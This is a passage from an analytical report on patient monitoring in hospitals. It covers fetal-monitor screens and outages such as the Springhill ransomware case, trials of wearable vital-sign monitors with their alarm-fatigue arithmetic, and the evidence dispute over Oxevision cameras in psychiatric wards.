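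Someone in the office can't tell from the trace alone whether the mother has just turned over or a sensor has slipped. In INFANT, more than a quarter of the red alerts that the expert checked came from the mother's own pulse, which a midwife at the bedside can test for by feeling the mother's wrist. But a tired or inexperienced midwife may need a colleague who sees a worrying trace and comes to help. Interviews at a single hospital can't show which happens more often.

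Another Australian hospital provided a natural experiment when its central monitoring system failed. Brown, McIntyre and colleagues (2016), in *Birth Outcomes, Intervention Frequency, and the Disappearing Midwife*, compared the periods with and without it, using records from 2,855 monitored women and a staff survey. More than half of each staff group, 56% of midwives and 54% of obstetricians, said they had spent more time with women in labour when the screen was off. These are recollections, and staff who knew the purpose of the survey may have exaggerated.

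In the INFANT trial, Brocklehurst and colleagues worried that midwives would leave women alone more if software was monitoring the trace. As a rough measure of presence, they counted how often staff logged entries at the bedside, and found 4.22 entries an hour with the software and 4.21 without it. Both groups used the same display system, which could also show traces centrally, so we can't tell from this comparison whether central screens keep midwives away.

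### The ransomware attack at Springhill

Staff at Brown and colleagues' hospital reported spending more time with patients when it lost its central display, but the loss of such a display at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, may have contributed to a baby's death.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays a ransom. Campus Safety Magazine's *Lawsuit* (2021) reports that when Teiranni Kidd arrived at the hospital to give birth in July 2019, computers on every floor had been down for several days because of a ransomware attack. She had high blood pressure, and staff induced labour. Her daughter, Nicko Silar, was born on 17 July with severe brain injuries and died the following year.

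Kidd sued, alleging that the hospital had not told her about the attack and that she would have gone elsewhere if it had. According to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2021), she also alleged that failed electronic equipment had prevented the doctor from monitoring the baby properly. HIPAA Journal adds that, according to the lawsuit, distracted staff had omitted tests that would have revealed the umbilical cord round the baby's neck, and a wireless system for locating staff was down.

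According to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Schneier's *A Death Due to Ransomware*, staff normally followed the heart monitors on a large central screen at the nurses' station as well as in the delivery room, so fewer people were watching during the ransomware attack. The obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell, texted the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the readout. She asked why nobody had notified her and wrote in another message that "this was preventable."

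These messages are strong evidence that the doctor didn't see the trace and believed it would have changed her decision. They are weaker evidence that the attack caused the death. For the attack to have caused it, the trace must have shown distress early enough for a caesarean before the injury became permanent, and someone at the nurses' station must have been likely to notice it on an ordinary day and call the doctor. Parnell also wrote the messages after she knew the baby was in poor condition, when any abnormality on a trace looks more obvious than it did at the time.

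No verdict resolved these questions. The parties agreed to settle in April 2024, according to This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital hasn't paid ransomware settlement, patient says* reports that Kidd filed a motion in May alleging that the hospital had refused to pay. The amount is secret. A settlement is not a finding of fault, so the link between the attack and the death remains an allegation.

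The Journal's account suggests that the monitor in the delivery room was still working. If so, the hospital still had the measurement but had lost the extra people who would normally have seen it, and apparently nobody had arranged another way to get a worrying trace to the doctor. This also fits INFANT, where most preventable harm occurred after the monitor had recorded the trace.

This may be why the two hospitals had such different experiences. Brown and colleagues studied a unit staffed for one-to-one care, which could do without the screen because a midwife was already with each woman. A ward that has come to depend on colleagues at the nurses' station to notice trouble does not have that backup when the screen stops working.

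### What a fallback plan needs

A single outage can now disrupt many hospitals at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The American Hospital Association's notice *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024) described delayed, diverted and cancelled procedures, and hospitals that had switched to their downtime procedures. Researchers later estimated that the outage had disrupted digital services at at least 759 American hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, more than a fifth of the outages they observed affected services that patients use directly. The researchers detected the failures by probing hospitals' internet connections from outside, so their figures don't measure how many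 patients were harmed or how many labour wards lost a screen.

A labour ward's plan should start with the bedside monitors. Staff should unplug each one from the network on a quiet day to check whether it still displays, sounds its alarm and prints. Women at higher risk should stay on a working monitor if possible, because guidelines recommend continuous monitoring for them and a Pinard can't provide it.

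The plan then has to replace the people who were watching the central screen. Suppose a ward has 11 monitored rooms, as many as PAHT connected to its screen, and a senior midwife needs two minutes to walk to each room and read the trace. One round takes 22 minutes, so the ward needs at least two people to check every trace every 15 minutes. A hospital that cut staff when it installed the screen will not have them.

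Those people must also be able to reach a doctor. If the hospital's phones, pagers and staff locators all depend on the same network, the ward needs handheld radios or a person assigned to fetch the doctor. Staff should also agree in advance which changes in the trace require a call, so that a junior midwife doesn't have to decide during a crisis whether to disturb the obstetrician.

If monitors fail as well, midwives will have to listen to the fetal heart themselves, and they will need working equipment. *Consensus Guidelines for Intermittent Auscultation in United States Community Birth Settings*, published in 2025 for births outside hospital, lists a Doppler with gel and spare batteries, a watch that shows seconds, and a fetoscope, a listening device that needs no power. Hospitals can't assume they have these. MacLellan and colleagues found Dopplers missing or awaiting repair at every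 site, and a midwife in Douthwaite and colleagues' survey estimated that her labour ward had between one and three, including one that was lost or broken. Paper charts are more readily available, since midwives in several units still use them when the wireless connection is weak.

Listening also takes more staff than most plans allow for. A midwife can't listen to two babies' heartbeats every five minutes, write down the results and help either woman give birth, so each woman who is pushing needs a midwife to herself. Those midwives need to have kept up their listening skills. A hospital could find them in its midwife-led unit, if it still has one, and have them lead a drill once or twice a year. During the drill, the ward would turn off the central screen for an hour and midwives would listen to the babies of some low-risk women.

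Finally, managers need to decide when the ward will tell women about the problem and offer to transfer them. Kidd alleged that Springhill never gave her that choice. When the fault affects only one hospital, moving a woman in early labour may be the safest option. In July 2024, another hospital could have had the same fault, and some emergency call centres were also down, so staff would have had to check that the other hospital could take her before moving her.

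## Wearable monitors on general wards and the clinicians who answer them

Wearable monitors give patients on general wards something close to intensive care monitoring. A clip on the finger or thumb measures oxygen saturation and pulse, and a patch or wires on the chest pick up breathing and heart rhythm. Patients can walk around while the device sends its readings over wifi to a screen at the nurses' station. As with the central screens on labour wards, the readings help only if someone acts on them.

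The main argument for these monitors is that spot checks miss many periods of abnormal vital signs. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O’Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites two Cleveland Clinic studies in which surgical patients wore monitors that staff could not see. Nurses who took observations every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for an hour, and about half of those in which blood pressure stayed low for at least 15 minutes.

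A Danish study, *Time to detection of serious adverse events* (2025), found that the first vital sign deviation came a median of 42.8 hours before a serious adverse event. However, many patients have abnormal readings after surgery and recover without trouble, so staff still have to work out which deviations matter.

### From the sensor to the treatment

Suppose a woman is asleep two days after bowel surgery, and the opioid she takes for pain has slowed her breathing. Her oxygen saturation drifts down to 86%. The monitor has to take a correct reading, its software must not discard the reading as an artefact, the reading has to cross a threshold, and the system has to send an alert. Then a nurse has to notice the alert and work out what is wrong, and a doctor may have to treat it. If each of these seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work only about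 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

Wearable monitors can fail for simple practical reasons. van Noort, Becking-Verhaar and colleagues (2024), in *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward*, interviewed ten nurses and five patients on a Dutch ward that used the ViSi Mobile, a wrist-worn monitor. Nurses had to charge the battery twice a day, and it sometimes ran out. The wifi connection dropped, and badly placed wires caused wrong readings and false alarms.

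Blood pressure is a particular weakness of this device. It estimates pressure from the time each pulse takes to travel from the heart to the hand, and nurses have to calibrate it daily with an ordinary automatic cuff. If an irregular pulse makes the cuff misread, the error can carry over into the next day's readings. Some of the Dutch nurses also found that the estimates became less accurate as time passed after calibration. Khanna and colleagues, who used the same device, acknowledge that nobody outside the company had validated its blood pressure readings. Seven years earlier, *Automated continuous noninvasive ward monitoring* (Khanna, Hoppe and Saugel, 2019) had listed meticulous validation among the problems to solve before hospitals adopted such systems routinely.

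Software can remove some artefacts by waiting before it sends an alert. If a finger clip slips for a minute and the nurse or patient pushes it back, a 90-second delay prevents a false alarm. Designers can also set the threshold at a more extreme value. Syan, Joshi and colleagues, in *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, describe a London trial that does both. Its alert settings differ a good deal from the readings that earn the maximum 3 points on the standard NEWS2 chart:

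| Sign | Alert in the London trial | 3 points on NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | Below 85% for 90 seconds, or below 80% at once | 91% or below |
| Breaths a minute | Below 4 for 30 seconds, or above 30 for 2 minutes | 8 or below, or 25 or above |
| Pulse | Below 45 or above 130 for 30 seconds | 40 or below, or 131 or above |

The sleeping woman would not set off a saturation alert at 86% under these settings, but a nurse taking her observations would give her 3 points for saturation alone. Breathing five times a minute would not set off an alert either; she would have to stop breathing for 30 seconds. A ward that uses such thresholds still needs spot checks, which can catch moderate abnormalities that do not trigger an alert.

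Alerts reach nurses in different ways. On the Dutch ward, alarms appeared on the patient's wrist and on screens at the nurses' stations and in the lunchrooms, so a nurse busy with one patient got no warning about another. In the London trial, the nurse in charge watches the screen, logs each alarm and tells the bedside nurse. This protects bedside nurses from some interruptions but adds a handover that can fail when the nurse in charge is away from the desk. The hospital where Khanna and colleagues worked sends alerts to nurses' phones. If the patient's own nurse doesn't respond, the alert goes to other nurses on the floor and then to the unit manager.

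The nurse can solve some problems alone, for example by waking the woman, sitting her up and asking her to take deep breaths. If that doesn't work, the woman may need naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, or a doctor who can look for another cause. Syan and colleagues cite a pilot study of wearables in which the average response time was 154 minutes. Detecting a problem within 90 seconds is of little benefit when the response takes that long.

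### False alerts and alarm fatigue

Much of alarm fatigue results from how rare real deterioration is, rather than from any failing by nurses. Suppose a hypothetical ward has 30 patients and two true deteriorations a day. Its monitors detect 90% of the deteriorations and produce 0.1 false alerts per patient per hour. That makes 30 × 24 × 0.1 = 72 false alerts and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alerts a day, so only about 2% of the alerts are true.

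A nurse with five of these patients would get six false alerts in a 12-hour shift, but a true alert only about once in seven shifts, after roughly 40 false ones. A nurse who has found nothing wrong 40 times in a row has good reason to finish another task before answering the next alert.

Now suppose the ward adds a filter that removes 80% of the false alerts but also lowers detection from 90% to 80%:

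| Per day, on the invented ward | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 72 | 14.4 |
| Deteriorations detected | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Deteriorations missed | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 2.4% | 10% |

The filter makes each alert four times as likely to be true. It also saves almost three hours of nursing time a day, if checking a false alert takes three minutes. But with the filter, the monitors miss one more deterioration every five days.

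Whether this is a good trade depends on how nurses respond. The number of patients who get prompt help is the share of true alerts that nurses answer promptly, multiplied by 1.8 without the filter or 1.6 with it. The filter therefore helps more patients if it raises that share by more than an eighth (1.8 ÷ 1.6 = 1.125), for instance from 60% to 68%. If nurses already answered more than 89% of true alerts promptly, even answering all of them promptly could not make up for the lost detections. This calculation ignores the chance that a spot check will find a patient the monitor missed. The same arithmetic applies to software that predicts deterioration, since it also looks for rare events.

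The invented figures are close to a real one. In *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards*, Rowland, Saha and colleagues cite a small pilot of the ViSi Mobile that recorded 2.3 alarms per patient per day, true and false together. That would be 69 a day on a ward of 30 patients. Rowland and colleagues had no data on how many alarms were false. A hospital needs to know that proportion, and how often nurses respond, to choose a sensible threshold.

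### The trial at Wake Forest

Khanna and colleagues tested continuous monitoring on two surgical wards at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina from October 2020 to October 2021. In this cluster randomised crossover trial, they randomised wards instead of individual patients, and each ward switched between continuous monitoring and the comparison method roughly every four weeks. They enrolled 3,791 adults but planned to analyse only those at higher risk because of age or conditions such as diabetes. After further exclusions, 798 patients remained.

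All patients wore the monitor, and nurses took manual vital signs every four hours throughout. In the comparison periods, staff covered the wrist displays, turned off the screens at the nurses' station and disabled all alarms except those for a few extreme values. The trial therefore tested the effect of showing the readings and sending alerts, separately from the effect of wearing a device.

| | Readings and alerts on (404 patients) | Hidden (394 patients) |
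|---|---|---|
| Median minutes with saturation below 90%, over 48 hours | 70.8 | 103.5 |
| Median minutes with pulse above 110 | 66.0 | 72.6 |
| Median minutes with mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg | 0 | 0 |
| Patients given new oxygen therapy | 224 | 214 |
| Patients given naloxone | 37 | 55 |
| Patients with a call to the rapid response team | 33 | 44 |
| Transfers to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
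| Deaths in hospital | 4 | 7 |

Time with low saturation fell by about 30 minutes, from 3.6% of the 48 hours to 2.5%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the estimated reduction was 14% (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the trial's three main outcomes. However, the adjustment included death and transfer to intensive care, which monitoring could have affected. The unadjusted medians also show a reduction, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result.

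In the trial, alerts did not significantly reduce episodes of low blood pressure or fast pulse. Low blood pressure was so rare that there was almost nothing to reduce. A fast pulse was common, but a nurse can seldom correct it at the bedside because someone first has to find out whether the cause is pain, bleeding, infection or something else. Oxygen saturation, by contrast, often improves within minutes when the patient sits up and breathes deeply. This fits the idea that alerts work best when the nurse who receives them can solve the problem alone, although the trial was not designed to test it.

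### What the nurses did

The trial can't show how nurses responded to the alerts because staff didn't document their bedside actions well enough. Khanna and colleagues had planned to grade each response on a four-point scale: no action, a nurse acting independently, a nurse notifying a doctor, or an emergency call. Instead, they counted the treatments and calls that appeared in the records and found no significant differences between the groups. About 55% of patients in each group got new oxygen therapy.

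Patients spent less time with low oxygen, even though no more of them received oxygen. Khanna and colleagues think nurses probably did more small things that nobody writes down, such as repositioning patients, rousing them and encouraging them to breathe deeply. Nurses may also have given oxygen sooner or adjusted it better, which the trial would not have shown because it counted how many patients received oxygen, not when they received it.

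Nurses may also have corrected some low readings just by fixing the sensor. When a clip slips and shows 84%, a nurse who gets the alert will push it back on, and the reading returns to normal. If the readings are hidden, nobody knows the clip has slipped, and the false low reading may last for hours. Some of the 30 minutes could therefore reflect better measurement rather than a change in the patient. The researchers did not collect data on signal quality, so they can't rule this out. Patients could also see the display on their wrists when the monitor was uncovered, and some may have taken a few deep breaths without a nurse's help.

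Khanna and colleagues suggest that alarm fatigue could explain why more alerts did not lead to more treatment, but they did not measure it. Their hospital had used these monitors since 2015, so nurses there may have handled alerts better than beginners would, or may already have learned to ignore some. The nurses also knew a trial was under way, which could have changed their behaviour in both groups.

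The researchers' public statements were bolder than their paper. HealthDay (2026) quoted Khanna as saying that continuous wearable monitoring was "no longer experimental" and ready for broader adoption. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Continuous wearable monitoring reduces time with low oxygen after surgery, study finds* (2026) described the oxygen levels as "dangerously low". In the paper, Khanna and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether 30 fewer minutes below 90% mattered clinically, and called for larger trials.

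The lower numbers of intensive care transfers and deaths are encouraging but could be due to chance. If the true difference in transfers is as large as the observed difference, a trial would need about 1,350 patients in each group to confirm it, by the formula given earlier for blood pressure checks. It would need more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

### Why an earlier study found a much larger benefit

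Rowland and colleagues reported a much larger difference in 2025. In their study of medical wards, patients who had only spot checks had 2.79 times the odds of dying in hospital or going to intensive care (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 4.25). The study came from the same hospital as the trial and used the same device, so better equipment or staff seems unlikely to explain why the results differed. Khanna and Saha were authors of both papers.

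The study looked back at 7,971 admissions in 2018 and 2019. Only some wards had the monitors, and patients went wherever a bed was free. To make the groups comparable, the study used propensity matching, which estimates from recorded characteristics how likely each patient was to be monitored continuously and compares patients with similar estimates. After matching, 25 of 1,329 continuously monitored patients (1.9%) went to intensive care, compared with 106 of 1,854 who had spot checks (5.7%). Five patients died in the continuously monitored group and 17 in the spot-check group.

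Allocating patients by free bed is a strength because it makes doctors less likely to have deliberately sent sicker patients to one kind of ward. But matching only works for characteristics in the records, such as age, weight and long-term illness. The researchers could not match on the reason for admission because the records of it were unreliable. A patient with pneumonia could therefore be matched with one who had a skin infection, though their chances of needing intensive care may differ greatly.

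Rowland and colleagues cite a national study in which 2.5% of patients under ordinary monitoring had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The rate in their own spot-check group was more than twice that, while the rate in their continuously monitored group was close to it. The spot-check patients may have been sicker to begin with, although the hospitals in the national study also differed in size and type.

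Another problem is that a server fault left few patients with continuous monitoring after September 2018. Even after matching, 89% of the monitored patients came from the first nine months of the study, compared with 75% of the others. Any later change at the hospital would have affected the two groups differently.

A subtler bias may come from how the groups were defined. To count as continuously monitored, a patient had to wear the device for at least 12 hours, so someone who deteriorated and went to intensive care after six hours could not qualify. The paper's methods section lists no similar condition for the spot-check group. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitoring has no effect and that 50 of every 1,000 patients in each group go to intensive care, 20 of them in the first 12 hours. The spot-check group then has 50 transfers and 950 patients who stay on the ward. The monitored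 group also has 950 who stay, but only 30 transfers, because the 20 early ones are excluded. The odds of transfer therefore look 1.67 times as high under spot checks.

Calls to the rapid response team were about equally common in both groups. Rowland and colleagues think this supports their theory that monitoring brought the team earlier, before patients needed intensive care. But the similar rates are also consistent with the two groups having different illnesses, and the records don't show when the team came.

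The trial and the matched study also measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Minutes of low oxygen can fall a little while transfers fall a lot, if the minutes avoided are the ones that would have led to transfers. However, the two studies' results on transfers can be compared. The matched study implies that continuous monitoring cuts the odds of transfer to about a third. The trial's best estimate is a 31% reduction in risk, and its confidence interval extends only as far as a 59% reduction. Medical patients may benefit more than surgical ones, but the matched study more likely exaggerates the effect.

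### Trials that follow the response

Other randomised trials suggest a modest effect. Syan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trials on general wards in which continuous monitoring was associated with 5% lower odds of death and 29% lower odds of a major complication. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trials used different devices and alert settings. Syan and colleagues criticise the meta-analysis for not considering who received the alarms and how those people were supposed to respond.

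A Danish trial also compared active alarms with hidden readings. Veeva's *Continuous wireless monitoring of vital signs and automated alerts* lists the trial with 400 participants. According to Khanna and colleagues, alarms cut the time patients spent with oxygen saturation below 88% by an average of 47 minutes a day. They suggest the larger effect may come from the Danish system's use of AI and its display on mobile devices, which could have made the data easier for staff to use.

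*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* followed patients for longer. Alerts from the monitors prompted nurses to work out a full early warning score, and the researchers measured new disability three months after surgery. COVID-19 restrictions stopped the trial at 57% of its planned size. New disability occurred in 43.7% of 517 patients with standard care and 39.1% of 230 with continuous monitoring. The 4.6-percentage-point difference would matter to patients if it were real, but its margin of error is about 8 points either way, and all the monitored patients came from one hospital.

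WARD-AMS, the London trial, most directly examines whether staff respond faster. It enrolled 200 patients at West Middlesex University Hospital, all of whom wore a monitor, and randomly assigned them to have alerts on or off. The main outcome is the time from a patient's first deterioration, as the device defines it, to the first response by staff. The researchers want to know whether alerts can reduce this time from 154 minutes to 60.

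The trial's definition of a response favours the group with alerts. It counts calling the rapid response team, moving the patient to a higher level of care or ordering certain new treatments, but it also counts a nurse acknowledging the alarm in the log. Acknowledging an alarm is quick and possible only in the group with alerts, so that group could look much faster even if no patient got treatment any sooner. The trial will also measure the time to treatments such as oxygen and antibiotics, which would be a fairer comparison. But the researchers expected only about 30 of the 200 patients to have an alert, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

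ISRCTN's *WARD-AMS is a study to determine whether the Portrait ambulatory monitoring system* (2024) lists GE, which makes the monitor, as the funder, and two of the trial protocol's authors work for GE HealthCare. Recruitment ended in December 2025, and the researchers planned to submit their results by mid-2026. A web search did not find those results.

A trial in Hamburg addresses a question closer to Khanna and colleagues'. WhichTrial's *Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Versus Routine Spot-checks in Patients After Non-cardiac Surgery* lists a start date of 24 February 2026 and an expected completion date of 1 November. The planned sample is 264 people aged 45 or over who have had abdominal or chest surgery, according to Clinical Trials Finder. The main outcome is how long patients have abnormal vital signs during their first 48 hours on the ward. The trial could show whether the American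 result holds in another health system, but it is too small to show whether monitoring saves lives.

### What nurses say after years of use

Most research on nurses' experience covers the first weeks or months with a new device. *Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards* (van Zeist - de Jonge, de Man-van Ginkel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies, seven Dutch and two British. Only one of these, by van Noort and colleagues, asked nurses after three years of use. Four of its ten nurses had extra training and helped colleagues with the device, so they may have been keener on it than most.

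The Dutch nurses were sceptical at first but became enthusiastic. They described the monitor as an extra set of eyes, which let them leave a worrying patient's bedside and still follow the readings. Before the ward had it, they said, they often discovered in the morning that a patient had got worse overnight. Now they noticed during the night and could act. Earlier detection came up in all the studies in the review. One nurse credited the monitor with a successful resuscitation after it showed a low heart rate.

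Nurses had also learned to handle false alarms. When the device was new, they went to the patient at every alarm, even obviously false ones. One common cause was a patient sleeping on one side, which made the monitor show no breathing. Three years later, nurses checked the saturation, the heart rate and the patient's position before deciding whether to go. This is a sensible skill that saves many unnecessary trips, but a nurse who relies on saturation could dismiss a true alarm, because saturation can stay normal for some time after breathing slows, especially in a patient on extra oxygen.

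Some nurses said they had always noticed a change in the early warning score when they measured vital signs three times a day, but worried that they could become bored and less alert to small changes with numbers on the screen all the time. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in plant operators. The nurses also complained that they grew tired of the monitor because colleagues left it on patients who had been stable for days, even some about to go home.

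Some nurses still examined their patients properly, while others looked only at the numbers. The interviews cannshow how common this was or whether it harmed patients, but it is a more direct sign of automation changing clinical habits than anything the Wake Forest trial measured. Some nurses also seemed to depend on the monitor. They said they no longer dared to let patients sleep without it, though the ward had managed with three rounds of observations a day until 2018.

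The review lists reduced interaction between nurse and patient among the disadvantages, but van Zeist - de Jonge and colleagues rated their confidence in all the main findings as low. *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients* (2026) used records from Oxford covering 144 people with COVID-19 on three wards, where a central screen showed readings from wearables but sent no alerts. The researchers compared how often nurses took manual observations when patients were and weren't wearing the devices.

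The median gap between observations was 159 minutes without the wearables and 198 minutes with them. Nurses chose which patients to monitor and when, so part of this difference may reflect how ill patients were at the time. After adjustment for high early warning scores and differences between individual patients, the gap was only 14.6 minutes, or about 6%, longer with wearables. Hospital policy required hourly observations for patients with a score of 3 or more, but the median gap for these patients was 123 minutes even without wearables, and 139 minutes with them.

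Nurses may have used the screen sensibly to decide whom to see first, particularly when each visit meant putting on protective clothing. If so, they should have delayed visits mainly to stable patients. The raw figures fit this pattern, with an increase of 51 minutes for stable patients and 16 for unstable ones, but the difference was not significant in the adjusted analysis. The researchers saw no sign that later observations harmed anyone, but they had not measured safety directly. More than a quarter of these patients died in hospital, so a small effect would have been hard to see.

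Fewer visits may also matter to patients for reasons unrelated to safety, and this ethical question is even more serious for patients observed by camera. The five patients in the Dutch study felt safer with the monitor and were glad that the cuff squeezed their arm only once a day. But they valued contact with a nurse who knew them and talked with them about their readings, and some found it difficult to have so many different nurses.

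A hospital can protect some of this contact through its rules. At Wake Forest, the monitor did not send its readings to the patient record, so nurses or assistants had to enter them. They could copy most of the numbers from the central screen, but they had to see the patient in person to assess consciousness, which the device can't measure. A hospital that sent the readings straight to the record would save its nurses some typing and could still require that visit every four hours.

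## Camera monitoring in psychiatric bedrooms

On a psychiatric ward, "observation" includes both taking vital signs and checking on each patient at set intervals, day and night, to make sure they are safe. Patients at particularly high risk have a member of staff with them all the time, which is called one-to-one observation.

Oxevision, a camera system from the British company LIO Health (formerly Oxehealth), lets staff do part of both jobs from outside the room. Unlike a wearable monitor, it has no clip to slip off and no battery for nurses to charge, but patients who dislike it can't take it off.

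The system has become a main subject of the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. Bereaved families and former patients say staff have used the camera instead of going to see the patient. LIO says it never designed the system to replace nurses.

### How the system works

The camera detects infrared light, so it works in a dark bedroom. Software estimates the patient's pulse and breathing rate from the video. It also tracks where the patient is and how much they move, and alerts staff to activity that could mean danger.

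In a demonstration that Channel 4 News watched at the company, a screen showed the patients' beds in green, yellow or red, depending on the alert. When the user selected a patient, a video appeared for 15 seconds while the system measured the patient's pulse and breathing rate. According to Health Technology Wales' *Non-contact, room-based monitoring for people receiving inpatient mental health services* (2024), this routine view is clear, while staff who respond to an alert see blurred footage. The designers chose these limits to protect privacy.

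Fifteen seconds is a short time to measure breathing, because missing one breath would change the result by 4 breaths a minute. Software can reduce this error by timing the gaps between breaths or by using more footage than it shows staff.

Regulators have approved at least one such system as a medical device. *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review by the consultancy SQW for England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, describes a system, evidently Oxevision, that has had Class IIa status in the UK and Europe since 2018 and US clearance since 2021. Class IIa covers devices of low to medium risk. Approval doesn't show that patients are safer on wards that have the device.

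Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at the University of Oxford, reviewed 45 papers on the system for the Lampard Inquiry (2026). Some of the papers tested whether a camera can measure pulse and breathing accurately, but these included studies of earlier versions of the equipment and of newborn babies, which provide little evidence about adults in a psychiatric bedroom. A nurse would need to know the limits of agreement for patients like those on the ward, including people who are restless, heavily sedated or under a duvet, and people with dark skin.

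Even if its readings were perfect, the camera would cover only two of the vital signs, pulse and breathing rate. It doesn't measure blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation or level of consciousness, so it can't produce a NEWS2 score. A patient who has had a strong sedative and is breathing 12 times a minute scores 0 for breathing rate, whether asleep or unconscious. If the patient doesn't wake when a nurse speaks, they score 3 for consciousness, but somebody has to go in and try to wake them to find this out.

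Two years after the inquiry opened in September 2024, Channel 4 News reported that 40% of England's mental health trusts use Oxevision, but it has also reported that half do. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* attributes the higher figure to data submitted to the inquiry, and gives it as the share of trusts that *have used* the system. Probably about half have used it at some time and about 40% still do. England has roughly 50 such trusts, so the difference is only about five, and at least one trust, South London and Maudsley, has stopped using it.

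### Studies of self-harm, falls and assaults

The best-known studies of whether Oxevision protects patients come from one organisation, Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust. All compared incidents before and after the trust installed the cameras.

| Study | Wards | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2022 | One male psychiatric intensive care ward (31 patients) | 12 months before, 12 after | Fewer assaults and less emergency sedation |
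| Wright and Singh | Two dementia wards | 12 months before, 22 after | Fewer night-time falls and fewer trips to A&E |
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2024 | One male and one female acute ward, plus control wards without cameras | Before and after installation | 44% less self-harm in bedrooms, relative to the control wards |

The first two studies had no control wards, so other changes made at the same time could explain their results. On the dementia wards, for example, hours of enhanced observation fell by 71% after the cameras arrived, but the trust had also changed its observation policy, and the researchers declined to analyse the figure further.

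Cameras could still plausibly help prevent falls. A person with dementia may get out of bed at night without remembering to call for help, and an alert gives staff a chance to arrive in time. The study is an early sign that this works, but it covered two wards in one hospital and counted only night-time falls in bedrooms.

The 2024 study is stronger because it had control wards, but its headline figure depends heavily on them. On the wards with cameras, self-harm in bedrooms fell by 22%. On the control wards it rose, and the published figures imply that it rose by about 39%:

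(1 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.78 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.39

If self-harm on the control wards had stayed level, the study would have reported a 22% reduction, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.32). Health Technology Wales gives the 95% confidence interval as −100% to +19%, which appears to be one-sided. By the usual approximation, a two-sided interval would run from about −53% to about +29%.

In a published critique, Chua and colleagues argued that comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another exaggerates the benefit. Donnelly pointed out that this depends on the number of wards. If self-harm had risen on many control wards, there would be good reason to expect that it would have risen on the camera wards too, and a 22% fall would be more impressive. With so few wards, one patient who self-harms repeatedly could account for much of the change, and nobody knows why self-harm rose on the control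 wards. The researchers also chose which wards got the cameras instead of assigning them at random.

Of 15 ward staff who answered a survey, 14 felt the system helped them provide better care, and all agreed that it had identified incidents they would otherwise have missed. Patients generally found it acceptable and said it reassured them about their safety.

Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, has cited 1,774 incidents in which Oxevision helped staff respond when patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. LBC's report of this figure doesn't give the number of false alerts, missed emergencies or patients monitored. Staff also can't know how each incident would have ended without the camera. The figure makes it likely that Oxevision has helped some patients, but it can't show whether wards are safer with it.

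### The dispute over savings and evidence reviews

When Health Technology Wales searched for evidence in August 2024, it found only three sources: the 2024 self-harm study and two studies estimating how much money Oxevision would save. It noted that all three came from one research team at one trust, apparently from the same period, so they might have counted some patients twice. Evidence to the Lampard Inquiry suggests the team was less uniform, since staff at a York consultancy wrote the two economic studies. But LIO, under its earlier name, had funded that work, and its employees were involved in the self-harm study.

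The larger problem is that the estimated savings relied on reductions in one-to-one observation that weren't statistically significant. For psychiatric intensive care, the consultants estimated a saving of about £72,000 per ward per year, mostly from a 7% reduction, but the confidence interval included an increase of 41%. When they left out results that weren't statistically significant, the saving fell to £1,140. For acute adult wards, the entire saving depended on an assumed 20% reduction, with an interval from a 13% increase to a 36% reduction.

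Health Technology Wales had described the intensive care results as robust to scenario analyses, but Donnelly and Christodoulou called them "highly fragile". The fall from £72,000 to £1,140 is hard to reconcile with robustness.

These models also conflict with the usual description of Oxevision as an addition to ordinary care. If the savings come from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, the financial case depends on staff spending less time with patients. This could be reasonable for a patient who no longer needs someone in the room. But a trust that bought the system to save money would have an incentive to decide that more patients had reached that point.

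Journals have retracted two papers on the system. The first, by Kekic and colleagues, appeared in 2023. Kekic and colleagues had listed some authors' employment at Oxehealth under affiliations but not under conflicts of interest, and the journal's anonymous review hid the affiliations from reviewers. They disagreed with the retraction. The second, an economic study by Buckley and colleagues, was retracted on 15 July 2026 because of poorly justified assumptions and a risk of bias. According to the published paper, the company was jointly involved in the decision to publish. Buckley and colleagues accepted the retraction.

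Kekic and colleagues published an extended version of their study in 2026, with incident data from six trusts. They reported a "promising association" between the cameras and fewer safety incidents, and called for studies with stronger controls. Their method assumed that the true effect was the same everywhere, which they had not formally tested. Stop Oxevision, a campaign group of current and former patients, links to a critique of the results in its summary, *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). According to the critique, the association was not statistically significant for four of the five safety measures.

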